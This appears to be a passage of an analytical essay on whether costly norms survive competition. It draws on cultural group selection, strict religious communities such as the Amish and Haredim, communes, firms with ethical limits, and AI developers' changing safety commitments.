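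Kenya's raiding norms are a problem for that second suggestion. In one Turkana area, cattle raiding causes half of adult male deaths. Most herders would gain from peace, and elders sometimes try to negotiate it, yet Turkana norms forbid raids on other Turkana and encourage raids on outsiders. Handley and Mathew argued that cultural group selection explains this combination better than bargaining within the group. But influential men might gain from raids that are bad for most people, and the friendship between the Rendille and the Samburu looks very much like a product of deliberate rule-making.

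Other critics questioned whether whole cultures compete. *Testing the Cultural Group Selection Hypothesis in Northern Ghana and Oaxaca* (2016) reports that fieldwork in these highly multi-ethnic regions supported neither the prediction that selection would make cultures more alike nor the claim that the cultural group is the unit that evolves. Carlos Santana and colleagues pointed out that people often adopt only some of a successful group's religion and mix it with their own. The theory may not explain which parts they choose. In *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture* (2020), Nettle suggested that useful customs may owe more to how people choose and alter what they copy than to selection among finished customs.

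Differences between groups may also come from their circumstances. *Educational attainment is associated with unconditional helping behaviour* found that helpfulness varied greatly between a city's suburbs, but noted that people might be adapting to different levels of hardship. If poverty makes people less helpful, a poor suburb that copied a rich one's norms might soon lose them.

### Who benefits from these norms

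The benefit b includes only what helps a group grow, win or attract imitators. Suppose Easton's merchants adopt a rule against exploiting foreigners that costs each of them 1 a year and saves foreigners 50. If Easton gets nothing in return, b is 0 and the rule fails the test at any value of F. Competition may even favour the opposite rule if the town can use what it takes from foreigners to outgrow its neighbours.

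Kindness to outsiders can survive if the group gets something in return. Beheim and Bell suggest that groups that depend on trade, or on each other's help after a bad harvest, may develop norms of generosity towards outsiders. The Borana herders in Handley and Mathew's study were the most willing to help members of other ethnic groups, perhaps because of the influence of Islam, which has followers in many of them. But if kindness lasts only when it is useful, people with nothing to offer are as badly placed as the villagers whom Gauthier's landowner can profitably drive away.

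Norms that improve members' lives are also at risk if they don't help the group compete. A town that closes its market every Friday gives its merchants a free day but loses a sixth of its trade to a rival that opens six days a week. The free day could still spread if merchants could move to the town and preferred to live there, because b would then include the people it attracted. But the free day would do little to protect the town against an army funded by the rival's extra trade. Conversely, a norm that is bad for members can spread if it helps their group, as in Assadi's example of early farming.

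Larger groups can extend fair treatment to more people. Nearly a million Turkana refrain from raiding one another, far more than any one person could know. If Easton and Weston had to unite against a third town, competition would begin to favour fair dealing between them too. But it would still not favour fair treatment of anyone outside the alliance, and if the alliance absorbed every other town, its members' fairness to one another would no longer be an advantage because it would have no rivals.

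## Religious communities with costly practices

The Amish travel by horse and buggy and usually end their children's schooling at about fourteen. The Hutterites, who like the Amish descend from a sixteenth-century Protestant movement called Anabaptism, live in farming colonies and share ownership of their property. Haredi (ultra-Orthodox) Jews follow strict rules of diet, dress and Sabbath rest, and many Haredi men in Israel study religious texts full time into middle age. People in all three groups give up income year after year to live this way. Their populations have still grown much faster than their neighbours' for most of the period since the Second World War, so income can't be the only thing that determines which groups gain ground.

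### Births, retention and converts

The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2026* (2026) estimates that 421,200 Amish lived in North America in June 2026, about 10,245 (2.5 per cent) more than a year earlier. At that rate, the population would double in about 28 years (ln 2/ln 1.025). Growth used to be faster. The Young Center's *Amish Population Profile 2025* (2025) puts the population at 177,910 in 2000 and 410,955 in 2025, a pace that doubles it in 21 years. The one slow year may be only an undercount in the almanacs and local reports that supply the figures.

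The first detailed Hutterite census found 58,392 people in 544 colonies in 2024 (Anabaptist World, *Census documents growth of Hutterite population, colonies*). A 2009 study had counted 483 colonies but not their residents, so the population then could have been anywhere from 47,092 to 55,352. Cahaner and Malach (2025) report in *Annual Statistical Report on Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) Society in Israel 2025* that Israel's Haredi population is 1,452,350, or 14.3 per cent of the country.

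| Community | Population | Growth per year | Years to double at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amish, North America | 421,200 (2026) | 2.5 per cent | 28 |
| Hutterites, North America | 58,392 (2024) | 0.4 to 1.4 per cent | Roughly 50 to 200 |
| Haredi Jews, Israel | 1,452,350 (2025) | 4.2 per cent | 17 |

Converts contribute almost nothing to Amish growth. Cory Anderson, a population researcher at Penn State, found only 154 people who had joined in the past 70 or 80 years, or about two a year. He also found that Amish women have 6.1 children on average and that about 85 per cent of people born Amish stay. Stone, Anderson and Thiehoff got nearly the same birth rate in *Amish fertility in the United States*, using a national survey in which they identified likely Amish households by clues such as speaking Pennsylvania Dutch and having no telephone.

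With these figures, each Amish woman has about 5.2 children who stay, so each generation is about 2.6 times as large as the one before, ignoring early deaths. If a generation takes 28 years, the population grows by about 3.5 per cent a year, close to the actual average since 2000. If every child stayed, growth would rise only to about 4 per cent. But if Amish women had 1.5 children each, the American average Anderson cites, the Amish would shrink even if nobody left. Costly practices can therefore explain most of this growth only if they help keep families large.

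### How a sacrifice can pay for itself

The economist Laurence Iannaccone (1992), in *Sacrifice and Stigma*, explained how burdensome demands could benefit the people who accept them. He treated a religious community as a club whose members benefit more when others contribute more. A mutual-aid fund, for example, is worth more when everyone contributes. Such clubs attract free riders, who benefit from others' contributions while giving little themselves.

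Suppose each member has one free hour a day. An hour given to the community is worth 6 to the member who gives it and another 6 in total to the others. An hour of work or entertainment outside is worth 10. If everyone gives the hour, each member gets 12. But each would rather spend her own hour outside while the others give theirs, which would get her 16. So they all go outside and get 10 each.

Now suppose the community adopts rules of dress and diet that make it awkward to work or socialize with outsiders, so that an hour spent outside the community is worth only 3 to a member. Each member now prefers to give her hour to the community, and each gets 12, so the members end up better off even though the rules only make outside life worse.

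The rules also deter free riders. A half-hearted member might get only 1 from an hour of communal activity. Under the rules, he gets 7 if he contributes, 9 if he stays without contributing and 10 if he leaves, so he leaves, and nobody has to identify him beforehand. But if an outside hour came to be worth 13 to people who left, even devoted members would leave. Iannaccone argued in *Why Strict Churches Are Strong* (1994) that strictness therefore strengthens a church only up to a point.

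*Does It Pay To Pray?* (Ruffle and Sosis, 2003) describes how Iannaccone tested the theory using American survey data from 1986 to 1990. Members of stricter churches attended, prayed and gave more, even after he adjusted for demographic differences. These data can't show whether the rules changed anyone's behaviour, because strict churches may attract people who would have been devout anywhere.

### Study and subsidy in Israel

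In *Sect, Subsidy, and Sacrifice*, Berman (2000) applied the theory to Haredi men in Israel, who stayed in yeshiva, a school for religious study, until age 40 on average, although many of their families were poor. Students could defer military service, but they typically kept studying long after they were exempt. Haredi men in other countries rarely studied full time past 25. Berman argued that long study shows commitment to a community whose members insure one another through charity, free loans and help in finding jobs and spouses. He also argued that the community's prohibitions work like a tax on outside wages, which gives women less reason to choose paid work over another child. If so, costly practices help cause the community's high birth rate.

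The theory also implies that subsidies may not make families better off. Suppose a family has to sacrifice 100 to convince its neighbours that it is committed. If the government pays 40 towards the cost of studying, less committed families can afford to study too. The community then expects longer study, until a family again has to give up 100 of its own and is as poor as before.

*Subsidized Sacrifice* (Berman, 1999) found some support for this in the rise of Shas, a party organized nationally in 1984 by Sephardi Haredim, who are mostly of Middle Eastern and North African descent. Shas won more public money for its schools and welfare services. Between the early 1980s and the mid-1990s, the average number of children per woman rose from 4.57 to 6.57 among Sephardi Haredim, but by only 0.71 among Haredim of European descent. The share of Sephardi Haredi men aged 25 to 54 in full-time study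 rose from 38 to 54 per cent. But Shas may also have made families more devout, which could have raised both figures without any change in what families could afford.

A 2003 cut in child allowances, which applied to third and later children born after 1 June of that year, allowed a cleaner test of how families respond to losing money. In *Adjustments to Reduced Cash Transfers*, Gershoni, Gihleb and colleagues (2025) compared families who had a fourth or later child shortly before that date with families who had one shortly after it. The second group lost about $9,200 over more than ten years. Jewish families in that group became about 4 per cent more likely to send their school-age children to Haredi schools, which offered free lunches and longer days, but they didn't have fewer children or work more. Arab families, who could not use these schools, had 10 per cent fewer children, and Arab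 fathers worked more.

The community therefore gained pupils when the state reduced its support for parents, though the state also paid for the schools. We can't tell from the results whether allowances encourage births, because families on both sides of the cut-off would receive the same amount for any later child.

### Communes and kibbutzim

Nineteenth-century American communes provide a test of whether costly demands help a community last. In 2000 the anthropologist Richard Sosis compared 200 of them and found that the religious communes outlasted the secular ones. After twenty years, 39 per cent of the religious communes still existed, compared with 6 per cent of the secular ones, according to Jonathan Haidt's *The Righteous Mind* (2012). This implies that about 5 per cent of the religious communes and 13 per cent of the secular ones collapsed each year.

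*Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (Sosis and Bressler, 2003) examined what 83 communes demanded of their members, such as giving up alcohol or wearing particular clothes. Religious communes that made more of these demands lasted longer, but the number made no clear difference among secular communes. Free riders should dislike giving up alcohol in either kind of commune, so screening them out doesn't fully explain the difference. Perhaps members argue less about the burden of a rule if they think it comes from God. Longevity may also explain some of the link, since a commune that lasts has more time to make rules and leaves more records of them.

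Ruffle and Sosis measured cooperation directly in kibbutzim, Israeli communities founded on shared property and equal incomes. Their subjects were 558 members of 18 kibbutzim, seven of them religious. Two anonymous members of the same kibbutz each chose how much to take from an envelope containing 100 shekels. If they asked for more than 100 between them, both got nothing. Otherwise, each kept what they took, and the experimenters increased the remainder by half and split it equally between them. If both took nothing, each ended up with 75 shekels, but either could gain a little more by taking some.

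On average, religious men took 29.9 shekels and religious women 33.7. Men who went to synagogue every day took the least, while religious men who went less often took about as much as the women. Ruffle and Sosis attributed the difference to shared ritual, because Orthodox Judaism requires men, but not women, to pray together in public. Cooperative men may also be more willing to attend synagogue. In the religious kibbutzim, people born there took almost eight shekels more than new arrivals, after adjustment for other differences. This gap is about twice the one between men and women, and suggests that commitment may be hard to pass on to children.

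Equal sharing also gives able people a reason to leave (Abramitzky, *Lessons from the Kibbutz on the Equality–Incentives Trade-off*). *The Limits of Equality* (Abramitzky, 2007) found that the most productive members were the most likely to go. A companion study, *Testing Self-Selection in Migration*, found that people who joined had been earning less than people who didn't. Rich kibbutzim lost fewer members and stayed more equal. Members who left kept their skills but lost their homes and their share of everything the kibbutz owned (*Farm Report*, Stanford Magazine). Kibbutzim also put applicants through long trial periods.

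A financial crisis in the 1980s led many secular kibbutzim to make households pay for more of what they used. By 2003 a small minority had begun paying members unequal salaries, and most kibbutzim did the same in the following years. Religious kibbutzim came through the crisis relatively unharmed. Ruffle and Sosis suggested that greater cooperation might be the reason, but careful borrowing would have protected a kibbutz whatever its members believed.

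### The Shakers and the communities nobody counts

The Shakers, a Christian sect whose founders came to America from England in 1774, lived in celibate communes, worked hard and shared their property. These demands probably kept many free riders away, and the communes lasted much longer than most. But with no births, they depended on recruits. A celibate community of 4,000 whose members stay for 30 years on average needs about 130 recruits a year to keep its size. The Shakers had several thousand members in the first half of the nineteenth century, but recruitment later dwindled, and by the mid-2020s only two or three remained.

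The Harmony Society, a German-American commune that adopted celibacy in 1807, grew rich from manufacturing and investments but dissolved in 1905 because it had too few members. In both cases, the community died out even though its members could cooperate very well and have plenty to live on.

People who study strict communities today mostly study those that survived, which makes strictness look safer than it is. Suppose half of all strict sects quadruple in size over a century and half die out, while every relaxed church stays the same size. At the end of the century, every surviving strict sect would have quadrupled, but a new one would have an even chance of dying out.

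Something like this happened among the Amish. By 1937 the last Amish congregation in Europe had merged with the Mennonites, a less restrictive Anabaptist church, and most American congregations had taken a similar path during the late nineteenth century. Modern counts also leave out congregations that have given up a central restriction, as when the Young Center excludes groups that drive cars, such as the Beachy Amish. Sosis's sample of communes has less of this problem because it includes many that failed quickly.

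### Whether the communities pay their way

A community can also grow because other people cover some of its costs. Haredi households in Israel pay a third as much in income tax, social security and health insurance as other households. Cahaner and Malach report that 54 per cent of Haredi men have jobs, compared with 87 per cent of other Jewish men, and that Haredi employees earn 56 per cent as much as other Jewish employees. A third of Haredi families live in poverty.

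The mutual insurance that Berman described exists and appears to help. In 2024, 25 per cent of Haredi households had trouble affording enough food, compared with 19 per cent of other Jewish households, a much smaller gap than in poverty rates. Haredim are also more likely to volunteer and to give money to their community. But mutual aid mostly moves resources within the community, and it can't replace the wages that full-time students don't earn.

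Public money also affects how many men study. The share of Haredi men with jobs rose from about a third in 2002 to 52 per cent by 2015, which Cahaner and Malach attribute to economic need and government policies that encouraged work, but then it stopped rising. The number of men in full-time religious study grew by 83 per cent between 2013 and 2023, reaching 169,366, probably because the state increased its support. The income that Haredim give up for study therefore seems to depend partly on state support.

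The Amish come much closer to supporting themselves. They pay income tax and property tax, including taxes for public schools that most of their children don't attend. Self-employed Amish may opt out of Social Security, the federal pension system, but they give up its benefits, and the community looks after its old people. Even so, the Amish depend on other Americans to buy their goods and, since they are pacifists, to defend the country. Ultra-Orthodox diamond dealers in New York also benefit in business from their strict way of life. According to Ruffle and Sosis, they trust one another enough to settle deals worth millions with a handshake.

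### Tolerance and the Israeli draft

Pacifist communities can quickly lose their neighbours' goodwill in wartime. During the First World War, American authorities imprisoned young Hutterites who refused to serve, and at least one died of mistreatment. According to EBSCO, many Hutterites then moved to Canada, which offered them an exemption from military service. According to the University of Alberta's *The Hutterian Brethren*, farmers there resented them as strong competitors who wouldn't fight the Nazis, and in 1942 Alberta's government banned land sales to them.

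Israel has a sharper version of this conflict because the exempt population is large and growing. In the country's early years, the government exempted about 400 yeshiva students, many of them refugees from schools destroyed in the Holocaust. It removed the cap in 1977. In June 2024, during the war in Gaza, Israel's Supreme Court ruled that the state had no legal basis to keep exempting Haredi students as a group. Only 2,560 Haredi men entered military service that year, and most of those the army counted as Haredi no longer identified as Haredi. The Jerusalem Post reported that the government was advancing a new conscription law while the exemptions remained under legal scrutiny.

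Tercatin reports in *By 2050, almost one in four Israelis will be ultra-Orthodox, study indicates* that Haredim make up 23.5 per cent of people eligible for service and may make up 40 per cent by 2050. If no Haredim served, everyone else would have to serve about 31 per cent longer than if all Haredim did, or about 67 per cent longer if the Haredi share reached 40 per cent. The principle behind the exemption has hardly changed since it covered 400 students and burdened other Israelis very little, but the burden on them is now heavy.

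### Numbers, wealth and power

Haredi growth has brought political power. The two main Haredi parties increased their combined share of the vote from 8.2 per cent in 1992 to 14.1 per cent in 2022, and both left-wing and right-wing governments have often needed their support, which the parties have used to win money for schools and yeshivas. The Amish, who make up little more than one in a thousand Americans, have had no comparable influence, and their growth has mainly brought them more farms and settlements.

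Haredim have grown much more in number than in wealth. They make up 18 per cent of non-Arab Israelis but receive only about a tenth of the net income of non-Arab Israelis. Their share of income can still rise as their numbers grow, but some of that income comes from taxes on other people. Tercatin reports a projection that Israel's GDP could be 10 per cent lower if Haredim don't become more integrated into the economy.

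Such forecasts can miss how people adapt. JTA's *Will devotion to study lead to economic disaster for haredim?* recounts Berman's warning in the late 1990s that public funding "simply cannot double itself every 17 years". His projection that Haredim would make up 12.4 per cent of Israelis by 2025 was slightly low, but the collapse he feared hasn't happened. The government cut child allowances and more Haredi men went to work.

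A low rate of leaving is weak evidence that people are happy to stay. Only 16 per cent of Haredi boys take any of the exams that Israelis need for university, compared with 86 per cent of boys in other Jewish schools. A young man who lacks those exams and whose relatives all belong to the community has a lot to lose by leaving. In Iannaccone's model, adults accept a worse life outside the community in return for something they value, but many of these boys lost outside opportunities before they were old enough to make that choice.

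Even communities that keep most of their children can stop growing if families become smaller. Hutterite women had more than ten children each until the middle of the twentieth century, but 4.8 by 1990. Haredi women in Israel had 7.5 in 2003–2005 and 6.5 in 2021–2023. If Haredi women eventually had 2.2, as other Jewish women in Israel do now, and 85 per cent of their children stayed in the community, each generation would be smaller than the last.

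## Companies that bind themselves to ethical limits

A company that binds itself to ethical limits has to cover the cost from its earnings, its owners' returns or new investors' money. The Amish, by contrast, can give up income and still grow because most of their children take up the same way of life.

Under perfect competition, many firms sell the same product, anyone can enter the trade and buyers always choose the lowest price. Textbook economics predicts that this pushes the price down until an efficient firm earns only the ordinary return on its capital. Suppose that return is 8 per cent, and a firm with capital of 100 has yearly sales of 100 and costs of 92. If refusing to exploit suppliers raises its costs to 94, it can't raise its price, so it earns 6. Investors can get 8 elsewhere and will eventually move their money, so the firm has to drop its ethical limit or close, unless its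 owners are content with 6.

### How much inefficiency markets tolerate

Real firms survive with much larger disadvantages. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson, 2010) reports that, within narrowly defined American manufacturing industries, the plant at the 90th percentile of productivity made on average 1.92 times as much as the plant at the 10th from the same measured inputs. In China and India the ratio was more than 5. In 2021, a plant at the 75th percentile of a typical American industry produced 2.6 times as much per hour of work as one at the 25th, up from 2.3 times in 1987 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Dispersion Statistics on Productivity*, 2024).

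A modest loss of output from an ethical limit is hard to see among differences this large. If the logarithm of plant productivity follows a bell curve with the spread Syverson measured in the United States, a limit that reduced the median plant's output by 2 per cent would move it only to the 47th percentile, and a 10 per cent reduction would move it to the 34th.

Less efficient firms can survive because efficient plants' costs rise as they expand, or because some customers prefer a different or nearer supplier. In Syverson's model, a firm stays in business unless its efficiency falls below a cut-off where it can't cover its fixed costs. An ethical limit therefore closes a firm only if it pushes the firm below that cut-off.

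Less productive plants are still more likely to close, in almost every country and industry that economists have studied. Most disadvantages fade, but the cost of an ethical limit recurs for as long as the firm keeps it. A plant typically carries 60 to 80 per cent of its productivity lead or shortfall into the next year, so at 70 per cent about half of a shortfall is gone after two years.

A company's room for scruples also depends on how easily its customers can switch suppliers. Syverson (2012), in *The Sources and Consequences of Productivity Differences*, found narrower productivity gaps in industries where buyers could more easily replace one firm's product with another's. Ready-mixed concrete is a good example because it is much the same everywhere and expensive to transport. Where construction was dense and buyers had many suppliers within reach, the least productive suppliers did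 not last. An ethical limit that lowers a concrete firm's productivity is therefore less likely to put it out of business in a remote town than in a big city.

Customers' preferences can matter more than efficiency to a firm's survival. Even among makers of near-identical goods such as sugar and cardboard boxes, Syverson and two colleagues found that a change in demand for a plant's output affected its survival four times as much as an equal change in its physical productivity. An ethical limit that customers like could therefore help a firm survive even if it makes the firm less efficient.

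### Prejudice as a costly preference

Gary Becker's *The Economics of Discrimination* (1957) contains the best-known theory of how markets affect firms whose owners have costly preferences. Becker described racial prejudice as a "taste for discrimination" that an employer is willing to pay to satisfy. Suppose an employer hires a white worker for 105 when an equally productive black worker would have taken 100. The prejudice costs the employer 5, so a rival without it has lower costs. Kenneth Arrow concluded in 1973 that only the least discriminatory firms would survive in the long run.

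An employer's preference for racial discrimination is bad, and nobody should regret its disappearance. But competition penalizes it for the same reason it penalizes a refusal to exploit suppliers, which is that it costs the company money. If white customers pay more to deal with white staff, the same competition rewards the employer who discriminates.

Pager (2016), in *Are Firms That Discriminate More Likely to Go Out of Business?*, tested the prediction directly. In 2004, teams of three young men, one black, one white and one Latino, applied for the same jobs in New York City with matching fictitious résumés. Pager later traced 139 of the employers in a business database. Of the 33 that had favoured a white or Latino applicant over the black one, 36 per cent had gone out of business by 2010, compared with 17 per cent of the rest. The financial crisis fell within this period and probably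 exposed weak firms faster than ordinary years would have.

The percentages amount to roughly 12 failures among the 33 and 18 among the other 106. The odds of failure were 2.8 times as high for employers that discriminated, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 1.2 to 6.7. Adjusting for size, sales and industry made little difference. Pager did not claim that discrimination caused the failures. Employers who rely on intuition when hiring may also rely on it when borrowing and investing, so prejudice may be a sign of bad management.

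Studies of women's employment give similar but less consistent results. Pager describes a 2002 study by Judith Hellerstein, David Neumark and Kenneth Troske, who found that American plants with more women were more profitable, especially where the plants had market power. But those plants did not grow faster over the next five years, and they were no less likely to change owners. Higher profits therefore need not lead to a larger market share, at least within five years. Weber and Zulehner (2009), in *Competition and Gender Prejudice*, found that Austrian start-ups employing unusually few women for their industry closed about 18 months earlier than those with a typical share. The ones that survived hired more women over time, so competition changed how firms behaved as well as which firms remained.

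Competition hasn't eliminated racial discrimination by large American employers. Kline, Rose and Walters (2021), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, sent fictitious applications to 108 of the country's largest companies and identified 23 that discriminated against applicants with distinctively black names. The worst fifth of the companies accounted for nearly half of the replies that black applicants lost. These companies either grew large despite their prejudice or acquired it afterward. If competition hasn't removed a preference that brings a firm so little in return, a good value with a similar cost could also last for decades.

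### Whether competition wears scruples down

A firm can also stay in business by abandoning an ethical limit. Shleifer (2004), in *Does Competition Destroy Ethical Behavior?*, explained how this happens when unethical conduct cuts costs. Suppose a bolt of cloth sells for 11 and costs 10 to make with adult weavers or 8 with children. An owner who hires only adults earns 1 per bolt. When enough rivals hire children, the price falls to 9, and she loses 1 per bolt. She may object to child labour as much as before, but she can no longer afford to hire only adults. Shleifer applied the same argument to bribery, inflated accounts and excessive executive pay. He also thought competition might improve conduct in the long run, because it makes societies richer, and people pay more for ethical behaviour as their wealth grows.

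This account fits owners who weigh their scruples against money. An owner with a side constraint does not, so falling prices drive her out of the industry instead of changing her conduct. Someone who measured only the conduct of the surviving firms would see the same result in both cases.

Vehicle testing shows how customers can push a firm towards dishonesty. Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, examined 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more competitors passed more cars, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Leniency is illegal, but it wins business easily when stations can't compete much on price. A trading house that cheats its customers risks losing them, whereas a testing station that cheats pleases its customers and harms people who breathe the exhaust. An honest station's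 reputation therefore puts it at a disadvantage. Stations with many competitors could differ in other ways, but the loss of customers whose cars failed is direct evidence of the pressure on them.

Experiments can isolate competition from such differences, though their results depend heavily on the design. In *Competition and moral behavior*, Huber, Dreber and colleagues (2023) tested 45 experimental designs from independent research teams on 18,123 participants. Overall, competition made moral behaviour slightly worse, by just under 0.09 standard deviations. If moral behaviour follows a bell curve, a person picked at random from the competitive groups would behave worse than one picked from the other groups about 52 per cent of the time.

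The true effect varied between designs by about 1.6 times the average standard error. With around 400 participants in each design, that is a spread of roughly 0.16 standard deviations, enough for competition to have improved behaviour in about three designs out of ten. The experiments measure how people respond to competition but not selection between firms, because no participant lost a business by behaving well. A small response in one sitting could become large if people copied the worst conduct they saw, or fade as they got used to competing.

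In theory, too, scruples can survive competition. Dewatripont and Tirole (2023), in *The Morality of Markets*, showed that intense competition need not crowd out consequentialist ethics, meaning concern for the results of one's conduct. But they found that it could lower the standards of non-profits and unusually ethical suppliers, which have the most to lose. Thanassoulis (2023), in *Competition and Misconduct*, found that markets with many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to new entrants by specializing, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional response, as child labour may do more than mis-selling a complicated loan.

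### Foundations, B Corporations and sin stocks

Some founders try to protect a company from such pressure by giving it to a foundation. An industrial foundation is an independent non-profit institution that owns a business, usually with a charter that requires it to keep the business going. Nobody owns the foundation, so nobody can get rich by selling it. The form is common in Denmark, where foundations control the brewer Carlsberg and the drug maker Novo Nordisk.

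Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues (2018) found in *Industrial foundations as long‐term owners* that Danish foundation-owned companies changed owners and managers less often than other companies, borrowed less and survived longer. They argued that foundation owners can keep promises that no court would enforce. Employees may be more loyal, for example, if they trust the company not to dismiss them whenever that would raise profits. In a review for Carlsbergfondet, the foundation that controls Carlsberg, Thomsen concluded that foundation-owned companies do about as well as others on profitability and market value, but warned that many of the studies have few observations.

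This evidence is stronger for survival than for growth. A company that borrows little and can't be taken over will tend to last, even if rivals outgrow it. Selection may also explain some of this longevity, because founders are more likely to set up a foundation for a company that is already thriving. A charter that protects the company doesn't necessarily protect its customers or suppliers. These results are encouraging for ethical limits because they show that an owner can give up the chance to sell without ruining the business, but they don't test those limits.

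Certified B Corporations come closer to a test. The non-profit B Lab certifies companies that meet its standards on workers, customers, suppliers and the environment. A benefit corporation is a company whose legal form requires its directors to weigh a public benefit alongside shareholders' profits. A company can be certified without being a benefit corporation, and vice versa.

Simon Parker and three colleagues reported in 2019 that North American companies, especially small and young ones, grew more slowly for a time after B Lab certified them. Certification takes up managers' attention, so some of the slowdown may be temporary. Owners may also apply when they expect to be less busy, which could explain some of it. Michael Dorff and two colleagues found in 2021 that ordinary profit-seeking venture funds were investing in benefit corporations. That suggests the legal form doesn't deter investors,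 perhaps because they don't expect it to constrain companies much.

Ethical limits also cost investors money. In 2009 Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk reported that American "sin stocks", shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies, had earned about 3 percentage points a year more than comparable shares. They argued that pension funds and other institutions shunned these companies, which kept their share prices low and their returns high. On this view, refusing to own tobacco shares lowers an investor's returns, but it also raises tobacco companies' cost of capital, which gives cleaner companies an advantage.

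David Blitz and Frank Fabozzi offered a different explanation in 2017. Sin companies tend to be very profitable and to invest cautiously, and shares in companies with those two traits have earned higher returns across industries. After adjusting for both traits, they found no significant premium for sin stocks. An investor could therefore have earned much the same return from companies in other industries that were as profitable and invested as cautiously.

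Even at the original figure, most investors would lose little by excluding sin stocks. If these stocks make up 2 per cent of the market and return 3 points more a year than the rest, leaving them out costs about 0.06 points a year, or less than 2 per cent of an investor's wealth after thirty years. An investor who excluded half the market could lose far more.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI promised

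Such limits are unusually hard for developers of advanced AI to keep, because a few companies are growing very fast, need enormous capital and believe that whoever leads will shape the technology. Two of the leading companies began with public promises about how they would compete.

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with and start helping any safety-conscious project that came close to building AI that could outperform people at most economically valuable work. It would settle the details case by case. In 2019 it capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their money, with anything beyond that going to its non-profit parent. Anthropic is a Delaware public benefit corporation. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, contains its safety rules. PC Gamer quotes the policy as requiring the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models"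 if its safety procedures could not keep up.

| Commitment | What changed | Reason the company gave |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: strong safeguards before releasing a high-risk model | Since April 2025 it may adjust its requirements if a rival releases such a model without comparable safeguards | The rival's conduct is itself the condition |
| OpenAI: a cap on investors' returns | Ordinary shares replaced it in October 2025 | The cap suited a world with one dominant developer, not many |
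| Anthropic: pausing when safety falls behind | Anthropic dropped it in February 2026 | Competition and a lack of regulation |
| Anthropic: security that would withstand most attacks by leading states | It became a recommendation for the whole industry in February 2026 | It makes sense only if other companies match it |

Competition was an explicit part of the reasoning in all four cases. OpenAI's new exception required it to first confirm that the risks had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Semafor reported that an Anthropic executive had told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". The company also cited "heightened competition" in a statement quoted by Firstpost.

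The new version of Anthropic's policy was weaker in some ways but not all. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company lowered none of its existing protections, added regular risk reports and promised to match rivals' safety measures when these were more effective and no more expensive. GovAI also explains the company's argument that falling behind would be bad for safety, because less careful developers would then lead.

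That argument is reasonable for someone who treats safety as a goal, but it would not persuade someone who thinks it is wrong to build a dangerous system whatever others do. It is also very convenient for a company that wants to keep growing, and any of its rivals could use it. If each developer keeps going because the others will, none will stop, even if all of them are sincere.

A pause also sets a growing company back more than almost any other limit it could adopt. If rivals double in size every year, a company that stops growing for one year falls to half its previous size relative to them. A single pause would be a one-time loss, but the old policy would have required another pause whenever safety fell behind again.

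### The dispute over military use

Anthropic kept a different limit that same month. It refused to let the US Department of War, the renamed Department of Defense, use its models for every lawful purpose, because that would have included mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. President Trump responded by ordering every federal agency to stop using its technology, and the department designated the company a "supply-chain risk". In court, government lawyers called it an "unacceptable risk to national security", according to the Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public*.

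By June the department had moved at least two-thirds of its AI work off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026), and it announced that it would no longer depend on a single supplier. Anthropic went to court, and in August a district court largely sided with the company, finding that the government had retaliated against it and violated its right to free speech (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). In September a divided appeals court upheld the designation, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case.

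Anthropic described the possible damage in the prospectus it filed to sell shares to the public, *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 26 October. According to Nolan, the filing warns that the dispute could do "significant reputational harm" however the litigation ends, and that customers might delay purchases, buy nothing or demand extra protection in their contracts. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds lost revenue and disruption. Companies have legal reasons to mention every serious risk in a prospectus, so these warnings don't show how likely the harms are.

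The lost contract, which the department had awarded in 2025 and which was worth up to $200 million, was small for a company of Anthropic's size. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates from the prospectus that the company had $131 billion on hand, so the whole agreement was worth less than 0.2 per cent of its cash. He puts its cash flow in the first half of 2026 at $3.9 billion. Most of the potential cost comes from the designation, which could make defence contractors and cautious businesses avoid the company. Growth did slow in the third quarter, but these figures don't show whether the dispute was the reason, or how many customers and employees the refusal attracted.

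Anthropic may have kept this limit and dropped the pause because the limit put a single large customer at risk, while the pause could have stopped the development of everything the company sells. The refusal also makes sense as a side constraint even if a rival takes the contract, but it does little to prevent surveillance once the department has another supplier.

### When a limit holds under pressure

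A promise that a company makes only to itself is the easiest to withdraw. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists nine versions in under three years. Some of the revisions corrected mistakes, and a policy on fast-changing technology has to change. But a limit that management can rewrite in a month restrains management only while they agree with the limit or fear the embarrassment of a public retreat.

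The legal form of a benefit corporation constrains a company less than its name suggests. Delaware gives directors wide discretion over how to weigh the public benefit against profit. Only shareholders with a sufficient stake can sue to enforce the duty, and since 2020 a simple majority of shares has been enough to abandon the form. The duty is therefore enforced mostly by people who gain from higher profits. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggests that some investors might still value Anthropic's shares less because of the form, but ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) describes the filing as leaving the company flexibility.

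The online marketplace Etsy became a certified B Corporation in 2012 and went public in 2015. Two years later, with its share price down and an activist investor demanding changes, it replaced its chief executive and cut staff. It then let its certification lapse rather than convert to a benefit corporation, which B Lab required for it to stay certified.

A company that writes its ethical limits into a contract gives outsiders something to enforce. When Unilever bought the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's in 2000, the agreement set up an independent board to protect the company's social mission. In 2021 that board decided to stop sales in Israeli-occupied territory. The next year Unilever sold the Israeli business to a local company, and the ice cream stayed on sale in the territory. The contract let the board bring a case, but by then the sale had already gone through. Ben & Jerry's failed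 to get an injunction, and the two sides settled.

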